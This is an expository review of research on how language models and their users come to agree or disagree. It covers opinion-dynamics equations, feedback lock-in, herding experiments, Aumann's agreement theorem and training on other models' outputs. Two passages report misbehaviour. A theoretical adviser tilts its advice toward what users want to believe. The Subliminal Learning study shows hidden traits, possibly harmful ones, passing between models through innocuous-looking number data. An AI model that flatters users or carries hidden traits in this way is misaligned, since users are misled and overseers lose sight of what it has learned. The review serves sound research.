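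By that measure, two personalized models could converge completely while both still gave Democrats and Republicans different answers. Convergence would then not help restore the shared basis for political knowledge that concerns Törnberg and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* identifies another problem, using a theoretical model of an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how its advice makes the user feel. The adviser tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Even users who anticipate the tilt and correct for it learn less, because the advice responds less to the facts.

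Personalization also requires feedback from the people it is meant to serve. If most Democrats have already left a chatbot, its developer has few ratings showing what they want, and the model may serve the remaining Democrats so badly that they leave too. A company with a mixed audience can avoid this by personalizing early, but one that has already lost a group would need ratings from elsewhere to win it back.

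## Influence that runs between users and models

Törnberg and colleagues' simulation let users switch models but kept each user's political position fixed. Real users may change their minds as they use an assistant, so their ratings may partly reflect what earlier versions told them. The premise that feedback doesn't depend on the models can therefore fail even if every user rates every model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which writing assistants, AI search tools and chatbots shifted people's opinions.

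Researchers have long used models of opinion dynamics to study how people in a group influence each other. In these models, each agent holds an opinion, usually a number, and repeatedly revises it after seeing other agents' opinions. The same equations can describe language models and their users. In the examples below, an agent's opinion is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly it favours encouraging advice over cautious advice.

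### Averaging, anchoring and ignoring distant views

In the model that DeGroot proposed in 1974, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of current opinions:

new xᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The weights are fixed, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose model A starts at 0.2, model B at 0.8 and their shared users at 0.9. At each update, each model gives the users' view a weight of 0.3 and its own current position 0.7. The users give each model a weight of 0.2 and their own current view 0.6.

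The Friedkin–Johnsen model, from the 1990s, adds a permanent attachment to the agent's first opinion:

new xᵢ = gᵢ × (first xᵢ) + (1 − gᵢ) × (weighted average of current opinions)

In an anchored version of the example, each model puts the 0.7 weight on its starting position instead of its current one, and the users behave as before.

| Round | A, no anchor | B, no anchor | Users | A, anchored | B, anchored | Users |
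|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Without the anchor, the gap between the models shrinks by 30% per round and the models converge. With the anchor, the gap stays at 0.42, or 0.7 times its original size. The two cases differ only from the second round on. The users' view affects both models equally, so it cancels out of the difference. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model is an anchor of this kind.

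The users' opinions change a great deal in both versions. If the users ignored the models, they would stay at 0.9, and both models would also reach 0.9 if they had no anchor. When the users do listen to unanchored models, everyone converges to 0.67, because the users' original opinion gets only three-sevenths of the weight in the final consensus. With anchored models, the users move further, to 0.5. They would end there wherever they started, because only they have no lasting attachment to their first opinion. If they also gave a permanent weight of 0.6 to their original opinion, they would settle at 0.77.

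Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, show that under DeGroot averaging, if every agent gives some weight to its own current opinion, the group reaches consensus from any starting point exactly when at least one agent's influence reaches everyone else, directly or through others. A and B never see each other's answers, but influence can pass between them through the users. Consensus is much rarer in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, report that if enough agents influence each other, the group agrees only when all the agents permanently attached to their starting opinions agreed at the start.

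Models without an anchor can also stay apart if they learn less and less from each round of feedback. Hegselmann and Krause show this with one agent whose opinion never changes and another who gives that opinion steadily less weight. The second agent still reaches the first one's opinion if the weight falls as 1/t from the second round on, but covers only half the distance if it falls as 1/t². By the same arithmetic, if A and B gave their users' view a weight of 1/t², the gap between them would stop shrinking at 0.3.

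Users' values can also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes an assistant that learns a user's values and then pulls the user back towards those earlier values.

In the third model, bounded confidence, agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each agent adopts the average of all opinions within a distance d, including its own. In an example with d = 0.35, A starts at 0.2, B at 0.8, one group of users at 0.3 and another at 0.7. A and the first group move to 0.25, B and the second group move to 0.75, and nothing changes after that. Adding a third group of users at 0.5 brings all five to 0.5 within two rounds, because its opinion is within d of all the others.

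Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* that this process always stops after finitely many rounds, with any two agents either in full agreement or more than d apart. When opinions lie on a single line, two groups separated by a gap wider than d can never merge. In their simulations with 100 agents, the number of final clusters generally fell as d increased, from seven at d = 0.05 to one at d = 0.25, but raising d from 0.11 to 0.12 increased it from three to four.

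Users may behave like this if they dismiss an assistant whose answers seem outlandish, and companies may do so if they discard unusual ratings as spam. Audience sorting has a similar effect, because a company receives few ratings from people who dislike its model. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) uses a less strict rule for groups of language models, where agents give more weight to similar opinions but don't entirely ignore the rest.

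### How a belief comes back as evidence

The agents in these three models exchange opinions but never gather evidence, so the equations can't show whether a consensus is correct. In Qiu and colleagues' model, each of N agents repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with independent random errors, and keeps a private average of its measurements. It also forms a combined belief from this average and what it learns from other agents' combined beliefs.

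How much each belief counts depends on its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. A trust matrix W sets how much of another agent's claimed precision an agent accepts. An entry of 0 means that the agent ignores the other, 0.2 means that it accepts a fifth of the claimed precision, and 1 means that it accepts the claim in full. An entry above 1 means that it trusts the other more than itself. The precisions then change according to

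combined precision next round = private precision next round + W × combined precision this round

Qiu and colleagues focus mainly on the case where one agent is a language model and the other N − 1 are its users, who don't talk to each other. The model trusts each user to degree λ₁, which represents the strength of preference learning, and each user trusts the model to degree λ₂.

Users treat the model as an independent source, even though it has learned from them. If 100 users have each made measurements with a precision of 10, and both trust levels are 0.2, the model accepts 2 units of precision from each user, 200 in total, and each user accepts 40 of those from the model. This first exchange is mostly useful, because nearly all of the 40 units come from other people's measurements. But the users then report their increased confidence to the model, which sends it back to them. The second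 exchange gives each user another 160 units from the same measurements, the third 640 and the fourth 2,560, although all 100 users' measurements together justify a precision of only 1,000.

Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which is 4 here. If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence dies away and everyone's combined belief converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while the precision of the private measurements grows only in proportion to time, so new evidence has almost no effect and the group settles on a false value with probability one. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The beliefs approached the truth at 0.9, approached it with too much confidence at 1.0, and settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

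Qiu and colleagues prove a version for any trust matrix, in which the threshold is a spectral radius of 1 (the spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues). The printed theorem refers to the private averages, but its proof concerns the combined beliefs. The private averages always approach the truth, by the law of large numbers. Each user in a locked-in group therefore has enough evidence to correct the error, but gives that evidence almost no weight.

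"False" here means only that the value isn't exactly right. In the example with 100 users, the equations imply that about 94% of the weight in the final estimate goes to the first four rounds of measurements. Those rounds contain 400 independent user measurements, so although the group is far too confident, its estimate would typically miss the truth by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of a single measurement. Lock-in would be more harmful if the early errors were not independent, for example if most users started with the same misconception. The formal model doesn't include such shared errors.

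With 100 users, trust levels only slightly above 0.1 are enough to exceed the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, because people may care less about a poll of five million strangers than about a talk with five friends. If a model gave its users a total weight of 1, however many there were, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the threshold would be λ₂ = 1. Lock-in would then require users to trust the model more than their own combined evidence.

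Although Qiu and colleagues apply the result to one model, the same equations can describe two. If two models learn from the same users, and those users trust both equally, the multiplier doubles to 2(N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is still the number of users. With 100 users and trust levels of 0.1, one model would be exactly at the threshold and two would be well above it. Because they receive the same reports, the two models would converge whether or not the group learns the truth, but in this case they would converge on a false value. If each model instead had its own separate users and enough trust to lock in, each would settle on a different false value.

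### Simulated believers and real conversations

To see whether something similar happens with beliefs in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent held a one-sentence belief about a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an authority played by the same model. It was presented to the agents as an expert, but its only information was the agents' own beliefs. Each agent then revised its belief according to a preset level of trust, and a larger model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

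The agents' beliefs became less diverse on all four topics, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. Beliefs about this began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they clustered near 0.9. In one exchange, an agent thought that Ginsburg's pride had damaged her legacy. The authority told it that staying showed resilience and dedication, and the agent then believed that her resilience justified the decision. The result held across eight runs.

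Averaging alone can't explain this outcome. DeGroot averaging never takes a group outside its original range of opinions, and if all agents had equal influence, it would have left this group near 0.5. Some of the extremity may come from the instructions, which told agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The same small model also played both the agents and the authority, so its biases may have moved all the agents in the same direction. The simulation shows that a group can reach an extreme view through discussion without new evidence, but it is weak evidence about how real people would respond.

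Qiu and colleagues therefore turned to WildChat, using it as a record of what people wrote rather than as training data. It contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over one year. The researchers removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, used language models to list the concepts in the rest, and arranged those concepts in a tree of nested clusters. Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if that cluster always held 1,000 concepts. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

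The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for GPT-3.5 too, and other measures also gave conflicting results for that model. They suggest that users may have moved specialized tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains such large differences in value-laden concepts.

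The second question was whether diversity began to fall faster when a new version replaced an old one. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the date of an update would suggest that the update caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Other measures supported this result for the GPT-4 update and the first GPT-3.5 update, but were ambiguous for the second GPT-3.5 update, where one showed a weak effect in the opposite direction.

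A third analysis followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each update changed the diversity of an individual's concepts, controlling for the date, language and other factors. All six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Both were in secondary measures that don't account for how closely related topics are. The decline in the main measure just missed significance, with a p-value of 0.07, and the p-values for the other three ranged from 0.35 to 0.98.

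Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity drops after updates. With their method, other events around the same date can look like effects of the update, and the GPT-4 data has a four-month gap. They also had to assume that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general, since OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. More basically, an update can change what people write about without any feedback loop. If a new version is better at programming or less likely to discuss religion, users will adjust, whether or not it learned anything from earlier users. Less diverse messages also don't show that anyone's beliefs became false or hard to change, which is what lock-in means.

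### Small biases and early leads

Laboratory experiments can isolate the feedback loop more cleanly. Work by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) indicates that feedback between people and AI can amplify small initial biases more than feedback among people does (cited in Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*). Qiu and colleagues caution that this kind of evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

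Opinion dynamics offers one explanation of how a small bias can grow. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) adapts the Friedkin–Johnsen model to people who read each other's messages after an AI tool has rewritten them. For example, suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.2 to their original opinion and 0.8 to the average opinion in others' messages, and the tool shifts every message by 0.05. The average opinion first moves by 0.04. People then write messages that reflect this change, and the tool shifts those as well. The average eventually settles 0.2 from where it began, four times the shift in any single message. If both weights were 0.5, the average would move by only 0.05 in total.

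Two companies whose writing tools had the same slight bias could receive feedback that seemed to confirm it. Their models would agree with each other and with the public, but the tools would have partly shaped the public's opinion.

Chance can have a similar effect to bias when agents see what others have chosen. Hashemi and colleagues tested this with language models, following the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from parallel online markets. The researchers generated 48 new songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently in one "world". In each of 16 other worlds, 720 agents acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song already had. Half of these 16 worlds listed the songs in random order and half in order of popularity. The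 study covered 13 models and 168,480 agents.

Visible counts moved every model's recommendations away from those it made independently. The average shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about nine times that of the original human participants when songs appeared in random order and about four times when they appeared in order of popularity. Different songs also became hits in parallel worlds with the same model and songs. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did for all 13 models.

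Human markets partly corrected themselves. In 15 of 16 worlds, people's later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than their earlier ones. When songs were listed by popularity, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Among the language models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still have occurred over a longer run.

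More capable models followed the crowd less. GPT-5 strayed from the choices it made independently about as much as people did when songs appeared in order of popularity, while the small model Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. Newer models may herd less on a task this simple, but the models that herded less still didn't reliably correct themselves. The comparison with people is rough because the humans listened to different songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Each world contained copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed group would behave.

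The agents' weights never changed during the experiment, but the results are still relevant to training. Agents that saw the same counts tended to favour the same songs, while identical models in separate worlds favoured different ones. If two companies trained models on the same public popularity ranking, a few dozen early choices might lead those models to agree, much as a shared preference dataset might. Even identical models could develop different preferences if they were trained on separate rankings.

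### Agreement that the models helped to create

Models may thus converge because they have reshaped their users, and this kind of agreement is not evidence that the models are right. In the example without anchors, both models and the users end at 0.67. A company that surveyed the users at that point would find that its model matched their preferences perfectly and also matched its competitor's model. It could not tell from the survey that the users had started at 0.9.

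Asking people who don't use the models could help detect this, but they probably differ from users in other ways, and they may pick up the models' views from friends or the news. Random assignment would solve the problem of differences between the groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for only some participants, and they point out that companies with their own chatbots could run larger and longer trials. Trainers could then compare ratings from people who had seen different answers, instead of treating every rating as independent of the model.

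Facts from outside the loop can also keep the group from settling on whatever it already believes. In a DeGroot network, if exactly one agent never changes its opinion and its influence reaches everyone, the whole group converges to that agent's opinion. In arithmetic or coding, answers that a program can check might act as that fixed agent. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire independently of people, among the forces that work against lock-in. However, the group also converges to the fixed source when that source is wrong, so a widely used but mistaken reference would lead everyone to the same mistake. On questions of taste, the only outside source may be what people preferred before they used the models. A company can't recover those preferences from current ratings, so it would need to have recorded them at the time.

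## Agreement through exchanged judgments and outputs

A company can rarely see its rivals' user ratings, but anyone can see how their chatbots answer. Two models might therefore come to agree by exchanging conclusions, without sharing any data. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about ideal learners in this position. His learners have the same prior but see different evidence, the reverse of Blackwell and Dubins's setup.

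### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two learners who estimate the probability of an event. They start with a common prior, and each updates it by Bayes' rule on private information. Their resulting probabilities, or posteriors, must be equal if both are common knowledge, even if the learners' private information has nothing in common. Common knowledge means that each learner knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

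Two learners can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. There are four equally probable states of the world, and users want encouragement in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1.

| State | Do users want encouragement? | States A considers possible | States B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | Yes | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | No | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
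| 3 | No | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3, 4 | 4 |

A's posterior is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. A can work out B's posterior, because it is 1/3 in both states that A considers possible. B can work out A's, because it is 1/2 in every state. They still disagree because B doesn't know that A knows B's posterior. B can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 A would think that the state might be 4, where B would be certain that users want encouragement.

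The proof uses the smallest set of states that contains the true one and whose members neither learner could confuse with a state outside the set. In the example this set contains all four states, since B confuses 1 with 3 and A confuses 3 with 4. If A's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same throughout the set and must equal the event's probability given the set. The same holds for B's posterior if it is also common knowledge, so the two are equal. In the example B's posterior is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, so it isn't common knowledge.

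### Reaching agreement by announcement

Learners can create common knowledge by taking turns announcing their posteriors. In the example, A announces 1/2, which gives B no information because A would announce it in any state. B announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. If the state were 3, A would now know it and announce 0. A instead announces 1/2 again, so B rules out state 3 and revises its posterior to 1/2.

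*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such a process always reaches agreement in finitely many steps if each learner's information can take only finitely many forms. But for any number n, there is a case in which both learners repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) later proved that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation. For example, two ideal learners could both announce 1/4 several times and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is an exchange in which one learner announces complete certainty and the other doesn't agree at once. A transcript of two chatbots debating therefore can't show by itself whether they are updating as Bayesians would.

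Approximate agreement needs surprisingly little communication. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proves that two learners with a common prior will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²) messages

however much either of them knows. To come within 0.1 with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000. The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all possible states. As long as the learners are likely to disagree, each message raises this average by more than δε², and it can never exceed 1.

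Working out what each message implies is much harder. Aaronson's procedure for learners with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion in this example. The 90% is also a probability under the learners' shared prior, so the actual probability could be much lower if that prior is badly wrong about the world.

Aaronson points out how much this process differs from human argument. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that her estimate is 90%. If they meet the theorem's premises, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

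### Whether learners should share a prior

Models with different pretraining lack a common prior, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. In 2013 Ziv Hellman proved that learners whose priors are close, in a suitable sense, must have close posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge. But base models such as Llama and Gemma differ measurably before any feedback. Aumann's other premises are also doubtful here, because post-training doesn't follow Bayes' rule and no model has a reliable account of what the other would have answered in every possible state of the world.

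Two copies of one base model that learn from different companies' ratings come closest to having a common prior. Even for them, the theorem requires more than its usual wording suggests. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in the proof: it must be common knowledge which prior the learners share, that both condition on their evidence, that they know what they know, and that their evidence is true. Lederman constructs six cases in which learners with a common prior have common knowledge of their posteriors but still disagree because one of these assumptions fails. For instance, the two copies would lack common knowledge of their prior if neither could tell that the other came from the same base model.

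Economists and philosophers disagree about whether rational learners should have a common prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson supports this view with a regress argument. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the teachers are just different evidence.

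*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) extends the regress to genes. Two astronomers might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite because they started with different priors. Hanson assumes that a rational person's prior should match what they would believe after learning which priors everyone happened to receive. Each astronomer must then think that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in circumstances where a finite universe really was more likely, and that this isn't true of the other's prior. Ordinary genetic inheritance gives neither of them grounds for thinking so, since it works the same way for both and has nothing to do with the size of the universe.

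On the other side, Morris (1995) asks in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* why economists accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. Morris also presents the argument that common priors would make public disagreement impossible, although apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Lederman replies that this argument needs the four extra assumptions as well. Aumann had already suggested that people can respect each other's judgment and still suspect each other of systematic bias. Gul (1998) objects in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that on one reading of Aumann's framework the stage before anyone has information is meaningless, and on the other it isn't Bayesian.

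Language models did have a stage before any information, because each network started with random weights. Two networks with the same design and the same initial weights are identical until they process text. If those weights count as a common prior and the pretraining text counts as private information, the base models differ in their evidence, which Aumann's theorem allows. But for the theorem to apply, the networks would have to learn from text as Bayesians do, and then infer from each other's answers what the other had read. Rival companies also use different designs, so their models don't start out identical.

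Hanson's argument seems to apply best to differences that come from the random seed. A seed that leads one model to prefer "freedom" to "love" is no more likely to occur in a world where freedom matters more. A developer who accepts the argument should therefore give no special weight to opinions that come from their own model's seed, but ordinary training does not make a model discount those opinions.

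### Disagreement with a common prior and public information

Learners may disagree even when they share a prior and receive all their information together. Bayes' rule applies when a learner finds out that an event occurred, such as a user choosing the shorter answer. Feedback often takes other forms, such as a report that one complaint is at least twice as common as another. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies learners who accept such a report as true but have no theory of how its source produced it. Each learner adopts the probabilities closest to its prior among those consistent with the report.

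There are many ways to measure closeness that give the same answer as Bayes' rule when the information is an event. They also agree with each other on statements such as "the chance of rain is between 60% and 70%", but not on every statement. In an example from Dominiak and colleagues, Alice and Bob both give three possibilities probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A scientific panel reports that the true probabilities are one of two sets:

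| | First possibility | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Set adopted by Bob | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| Set adopted by Alice | 0.335 | 0.405 | 0.260 |

Alice measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Bob by a measure based on square roots. They disagree by at most 6.5 percentage points, but that is enough to make them want to bet against each other. Announcing their posteriors wouldn't help, because neither has any private information to reveal. If they shared a prior over what the panel would report in each circumstance, both could apply Bayes' rule to the report and would agree. Developers make a somewhat similar choice of measure when they decide which divergence to use when penalizing a model for moving away from its reference.

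### Settling disagreements with outcomes

Some recent procedures reach agreement without a common prior by checking predictions against outcomes. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) starts with two models that make different predictions about the same cases. Suppose models A and B predict how likely users are to approve each answer. In a group of 10,000 conversations, A's prediction is always higher than B's, and their averages are 70% and 40%. If users approved 50% of those answers, the data contradict both models. The procedure corrects one of them, for example by lowering all of A's predictions for the group by 20 points. It repeats this on other groups where the models differ until they nearly agree on nearly every case.

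The process must end because every correction makes a model more accurate. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on a share α of cases. In at least half of those cases, the same model gives the higher prediction. On that group, at least one model's average must be wrong by ε/2 or more, so correcting it lowers its mean squared error over all cases by at least αε²/8. The two models' mean squared errors add up to at most 2 at the start, so the process makes no more than 16/(αε²) corrections.

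Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. Two models might agree on a 50% chance of rain every day even if some deeper pattern determined each day's weather in advance. The original type of network may also be unable to represent the corrected models, since the procedure adds corrections on top of the networks instead of retraining them.

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) study two parties, A and B, who discuss a new case each day. The parties take turns predicting the outcome and then see it. Each party's predictions must be calibrated given the other's last prediction. For example, on the days when B says 80% and A replies 60%, the event should happen 60% of the time. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that adjusts any model's predictions to meet this condition approximately.

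If both parties meet the calibration condition, then over enough days they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound without requiring a common prior. The number of rounds is limited because a calibrated reply that differs from the previous remark by ε has an average squared error that is lower by ε², and the error can't fall below zero. If the parties only need to agree on what to do, they can exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds instead of 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

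Rival companies could use either method to agree on whether a user will approve of an answer, because they would soon see the user's reaction. Their assistants might still behave differently if one company wanted approval and the other wanted accuracy. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues in which two models also come to agree on the best action for each case, but this assumes that both models share a decision task. For career advice, there may be no agreed outcome to check.

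*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) instead has agents exchange messages until some common prior fits all their posteriors. An algorithm then finds such a prior, which may not be one any agent started with.

### What a conclusion leaves out

Learners can agree without combining what they know, a problem that *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) takes up. A forum review of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's first paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Whatever they rolled, each puts the probability at 1/6. They already agree, so they learn nothing by announcing their probabilities, although announcing their rolls would settle the question.

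Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, because slightly different probabilities usually reveal the hidden information. If both dice landed on six 17.0% of the time and on five 16.8% of the time, someone who announced 17.0% would reveal a six. But this requires exact announcements, and people who watch a chatbot see only sampled answers. They would need about 140,000 answers to distinguish 17.0% from 16.8% with reasonable confidence. Announcing only a preferred action can lose even more information. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that the value of the action agreed on this way can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

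A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example of Aumann's, two people start out knowing nothing about a coin's bias. Someone who has seen one head gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If A announces 2/3 and B announces 1/3, their pooled evidence would support 1/2 if they had seen the same number of tosses, but 3/7 if A had seen one toss and B four.

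The evidence may overlap too. In another example from the forum review, a coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of two flips without knowing which flip the other saw. If both saw heads, each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Their combined evidence supports 90% if they saw the same flip, but about 99% if they saw different ones. After exchanging probabilities, both are 94% sure. Two chatbots that give the same answer may likewise have learned it from the same web page, in which case treating them as independent sources counts that page twice.

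A trained model's answers also reflect both what users wanted and the tendencies the model started with. Suppose a chatbot gives encouraging advice 40% of the time after training with a KL penalty and β = 1. It may have started at 20% and learned from ratings in which 73% of users preferred encouragement, or started at 40% and learned from ratings in which users were evenly divided. A rival company that sees only the answers can't tell which happened, although the two cases have very different implications for its own model.

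### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train models on other models' outputs, sometimes deliberately to copy a stronger model's abilities and sometimes because those outputs are already on the web. This training makes a model imitate the answers but includes no step for working out what evidence led to them.

Imitation can make models more alike without moving them towards what users want. Suppose model A's own training data would lead it to give encouraging advice 20% of the time, and model B's would lead it to do so 80% of the time. If each new version instead learns half from its own data and half from the other model's latest outputs, they settle at 40% and 60%. The gap shrinks only from 60 points to 20 because each model keeps learning from its own data. If users want encouragement 90% of the time, the exchange moves A closer to that rate and B further from it.

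In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Generated Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) used theory and experiments to find that models can benefit from concepts missing from their own training data, but that their performance on shared tasks can also become more alike. Exchanged outputs can therefore carry useful information, especially where one model has seen something the other hasn't, but the receiving model also takes on the other's errors and habits.

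Some of those habits may be invisible in the outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, through numbers or solutions to mathematics problems.

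The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on GPT-4.1 nano's numbers, didn't reliably pick up its preferences. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. If a teacher and a student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs, with a small enough step, won't move it away from what the teacher learned and will generally move it closer. Roughly speaking, the weight changes that made the teacher favor owls also slightly changed its numbers, and in an identical network, learning to copy those numbers partly reproduces the same weight changes. In a network with different weights, matching the numbers requires different changes,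 which have no particular connection with owls.

An ideal learner wouldn't come to prefer owls from these numbers, because they aren't evidence that owls are better than other animals. Cloud and colleagues found that placing the numbers in a model's prompt, without changing its weights, didn't pass on the preference either. Training on outputs can make closely related models more alike on subjects that the outputs never mention. Rival companies' models usually have different bases, so they are more likely to pick up each other's visible habits than hidden ones.

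## Similarity among deployed models and its causes

Released chatbots have been through several of these processes, including pretraining on overlapping text, imitation of other models and training on users' reactions. Different companies' models often give the same idea in response to an open-ended request, yet a classifier can tell almost perfectly which model wrote a given answer.

### Shared ideas

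Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as one for a metaphor about time. They report detailed results for 25 of the models, which answered each request 50 times. To compare answers, they turned each one into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the cosine similarity between vectors. Within a single model, the average similarity of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

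For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and a format. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models is little evidence that they share ideas. However, 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, while Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs did so about two to three times as often, so the models do still repeat some ideas.

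When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the ideas directly, they found that 90% of the 43 models' metaphors for time involved a river, as did 81% of those from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Across all the topics, the most effective rewordings of the prompt reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. One of these rewordings told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery.

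People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a common human habit. Testing this would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few from crowdworkers but didn't use them, because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

### Recognizable authors

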